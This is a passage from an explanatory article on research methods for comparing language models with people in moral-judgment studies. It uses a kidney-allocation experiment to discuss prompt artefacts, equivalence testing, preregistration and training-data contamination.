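The first three labels all describe a lottery, and they gave similar results. "Decline to choose" means something different, so its lower figure is not a sign of instability, but it does make the preference harder to interpret. Hosseini and colleagues see a commitment to giving both patients an equal chance. However, most answers still went to the third option when it no longer offered a lottery, so some of the models may have been reluctant to choose between the patients. Models are not always reluctant to do so. In an earlier kidney study led by Dickerson, they rarely chose to flip a coin when the patients differed in age, health or number of dependants.

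The random option was also always last in the list, including in all the checks. Many models from 2024 and earlier favoured the last option, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it here in every trial, whatever its label. Position cannot explain all the results, because the models chose Patient A in 24.2 per cent of trials when the patients knew the risk and in 7.5 per cent when they had no easy way of knowing. Still, the most obvious missing check is to reverse the order of the options, which would be easy to do.

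The result might also be specific to kidneys. Hosseini and colleagues wrote similar scenarios about lung cancer treatment and hip replacement, with smoking as the habit. The models chose Patient A in 16.0 per cent of kidney trials, 11.9 per cent of lung trials and 23.3 per cent of hip trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning varied much more than these averages. It always left the decision to chance for kidneys and lungs but chose Patient A in 85 per cent of hip trials. Nobody has tested these versions on people, so the check shows that the models' preference for chance extends to other treatments, but not whether the models also differ from people there.

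Reasoning did not bring the models closer to people, which it should have done if they had answered too hastily. The seven models that could run with or without reasoning chose at random slightly more often with it (88.0 per cent) than without it (81.5 per cent). Hosseini and colleagues also collected written reasoning from five configurations. In 279 answers, the model had rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. Of these answers, 97 per cent acknowledged B's responsibility and gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside, so the models had probably not overlooked it. The evidence for why they chose at random is weaker, because a stated reason may not be the real cause and the answers were sorted by a simple keyword search.

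Finally, a few very consistent models could dominate the results if each answer counted as independent. Depending on the question, the median configuration gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 per cent of a condition's sessions. Hosseini and colleagues therefore base their general claims on the 19 configurations rather than on thousands of separate answers. Most configurations chose at random nearly every time, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people but gave the kidney to B in about 20 per cent of trials. Even 19 overstates the number of independent cases, since seven of the 12 models appear twice.

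Even when many models show the same difference, researchers still need to vary the prompt. When Marks and Vollberg asked about one sum of money per prompt, eight of nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people rate the two about equally. But when two of the models rated all the sums together, the asymmetry disappeared in one and reversed in the other, so it is a prompt artefact. The kidney gap, by contrast, changes in size but keeps its sign when the prompt changes.

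### Gaps no larger than the effect of the format

The three responsibility questions from the first experiment are a harder test because the gaps are small. The last column of the table adds the shift caused by separate prompts to the original gap.

| B is responsible for | People | Models, in conversation | Gap | Shift with separate prompts | Gap with separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
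| The habit | 4.42 | 4.43 | +0.01 | −0.39 | −0.38 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.37 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.04 |

Hosseini and colleagues report near-complete agreement on the habit and lower ratings from the models on the other two questions. With separate prompts, they would have reported agreement on the last question and lower ratings on the first two. The averages understate how much the answers changed, because ratings rose in some configurations and fell in others. The typical change for one configuration on one question was 0.44 points.

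Most of the gaps between models and people in the second experiment are less likely to be artefacts of the prompt. Changing the format moved a configuration's rating by an average of 0.56 points on the seven-point scale. The models were 1.71 points above people on unfairness, 1.94 below them on whether losing the kidney was B's own fault, and 1.28 below them on responsibility for the kidney failure. On responsibility for the habit, they were only 0.57 below, about the same as the average format effect. Models and people had seemed to agree on this question in the first experiment.

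Hosseini and colleagues reply that human data exist only for sessions with several scenarios, so their main comparison is between matched conditions. This is a fair defence for the first experiment, where people and models both went through all eight scenarios. The comparison supports the claim that models and people give the same average rating for the habit in such a session. Nobody has tested whether people's ratings would also fall if they answered a single question, so the comparison does not support the broader claim that models and people judge responsibility alike.

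### How to show that two results are equivalent

The claim of agreement on the habit is based partly on a non-significant test (p = 0.81). Such a result is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a difference large enough to matter, especially in a small sample. A researcher who runs a few sessions in each of two formats and finds no significant difference has therefore not shown that the format is harmless. A significant difference, on the other hand, may be too small to matter. In the kidney study, 72 per cent of the 130 comparisons between formats were significant, but each comparison used so many answers that even a trivial shift can be significant.

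An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. The researcher has to show that the difference is small, instead of assuming so until the data prove otherwise. The usual method is called two one-sided tests:

1. Choose a tolerance, Δ, the largest difference that would not matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference of −Δ or lower.
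3. Test whether they rule out a difference of +Δ or higher.
4. Conclude that the results are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

When each test uses the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The table applies a tolerance of 0.25 points to three invented comparisons of formats.

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
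|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.23 to 0.43 | Not significant | Not shown |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Significant | Equivalent |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.33 to 0.47 | Significant | Not equivalent |

In the first row, there are too few data to tell. In the second, the format has a real effect, but it is too small to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the difference between two models' ratings on a five-point scale had a 90 per cent interval of 0.002 to 0.229. This excludes zero but lies within the chosen tolerance of 0.25.

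The tolerance should depend on the claim the researcher wants to make. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at 5 percentage points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and reported results for 3 and 7 points so that readers could apply a stricter or looser standard. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* chose 3 points out of 100, partly because people rating the same translation typically differ by more than that.

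Researchers should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough for the test to succeed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest tolerance at which each of its results would have passed, and treats these figures only as limits on how large the effects could be. One result would have needed a tolerance of 0.427, and the paper describes it as inconclusive because nobody could reasonably call a difference that large negligible.

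Hosseini and colleagues did not set a tolerance, so applying one now is only an illustration. If the tolerance is 0.25 points on the five-point scale, the format shift on the habit question fails because its estimate, −0.39, is outside that range. The estimates for the other two shifts, −0.21 and +0.15, are inside it, but to pass, their whole intervals must be inside too. With 19 configurations, the standard deviation of the shifts would have to be below about 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The typical configuration moved by 0.44 points, so neither is likely to pass.

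A tolerance can also support a claim that two results differ, if the interval lies entirely outside the tolerance, on the same side, for every defensible prompt. Suppose a difference of up to 10 percentage points in the share of random choices would not matter. The smaller of the two estimates of the kidney gap is 35 points. Even if the configurations disagreed as much as possible, with each choosing at random either always or never, its 90 per cent interval would run from about 15 to 55 points. The kidney gap therefore meets this condition in both formats, although option order has not been tested and testing it could change this conclusion.

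Showing equivalence often takes more data than researchers expect. If the true difference is zero, the number of paired comparisons needed for an 80 per cent chance of success is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 + 1.282) × SD / Δ]²

where SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With an SD of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.25, *n* is 35. If the comparison is between formats and the claim is about models in general, that means 35 models, however many times each one answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, but both one-sided tests have to succeed, and the smaller number gives only a 60 per cent chance of that. The same paper points out that the requirement rises without limit as the true difference approaches the tolerance. With a true difference of 0.15, the example would need about 155 models.

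### An order of work

The following steps combine these checks. They apply both to studies that describe a model and to studies that use one in place of people, except that the latter can choose their main prompt by its accuracy on separate human data.

1. **Fix the plan.** Before collecting data, write down the claim, the unit of analysis, the tolerance, every prompt variant, and the rules for refusals, invalid answers and retries.
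2. **Check comprehension.** Do this in separate sessions.
3. **Match the human design.** Give the model as many scenarios per session as each person saw, in the same kind of order and with the same answer options.
4. **Vary one factor at a time.** Then combine the changes that mattered. In the kidney study, separate prompts lowered the random share by 19 points and "decline to choose" lowered it by 20. If the two effects simply added up, the share would be about 44 per cent and no longer a majority, but nobody has tested them together.
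5. **Report every variant.** Include those that contradict the claim, for example in a specification curve.
6. **Publish the materials.** Readers need the exact prompts, the raw replies, the model versions and the dates of testing.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends registering the plan publicly, and offers a template. One argument for registration is that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, a researcher can try hundreds of prompts without anyone knowing, although some economists think the low cost makes registration pointless. A researcher could still search first and register the winning prompt afterwards, so the template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried during piloting.

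*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter solution, which is to run the main test on a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can have tuned the prompts on it. The researcher registers the prompts, a rule for deciding which future model qualifies, and the share of invalid answers above which they will move on to the next model. This suits claims about language models in general, but not descriptions of a model already in use.

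Exact records matter because companies can change or withdraw a model. Lin advises storing the prompts exactly as sent and the complete replies before any processing, so that others can check how the researcher extracted the answers. Raw replies would also help readers of the kidney study, which gives two sets of figures for configurations without reasoning. In the main text, the share choosing Patient A fell from 37.4 to 12.6 per cent when the patients could not have known the risk, but the appendix gives 30.6 and 10.3 per cent.

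A checklist does not guarantee a complete report. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reproduces a checklist item that calls for the date of access and the exact version of each model, not a generic name. The paper's answer to this item gives OpenAI's model as "gpt-4o", without a version or date.

### What no prompt check can rule out

A model may have seen the original study in training, and changing the prompt does not remove what it learned there. Chan and colleagues published their results on 30 April 2024, before any of the 12 models was released, so exposure is possible but not proven.

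Exposure threatens some findings more than others. A model that repeated the published human results would give the kidney to Patient A about two thirds of the time, but the models did not. Copying therefore cannot explain the allocation gap, though it could explain why models and people rated the habit so similarly. Exposure could still contribute to the gap indirectly, for example if a model had learned ethicists' arguments against judging patients by their past behaviour.

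Researchers can look for signs that a model saw a study in training. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a study's reference and main claim but no data, asked for the effect size, and flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. An informed guess can also be that close, so a flag is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the model saw the study.

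Wu and colleagues asked models to name the source paper from the experimental materials alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 papers, and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Gemini tended to match the human data better when its answer was closer to the real title, but the correlation was only 0.108 and not significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognising a study does not seem to affect the match. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result does not rule out an effect, which is why equivalence tests exist. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.26, so a modest effect remains possible. A model could also have learned a study's results without being able to recall its title.

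For fully open models, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching the training data for the study materials. For commercial models, it suggests using material that is unlikely to have been in the training data or that appeared after the model's stated cut-off date, although outsiders cannot verify that date. The safest option is to write new scenarios and collect new human answers after the model's release. This matters most when the model is meant to replace participants. Jessica Hullman's conditions for substituting a model's answers directly for people's include that the study materials do not overlap with the training data, since a model that has memorised old results may predict them well and still fail on a new question.
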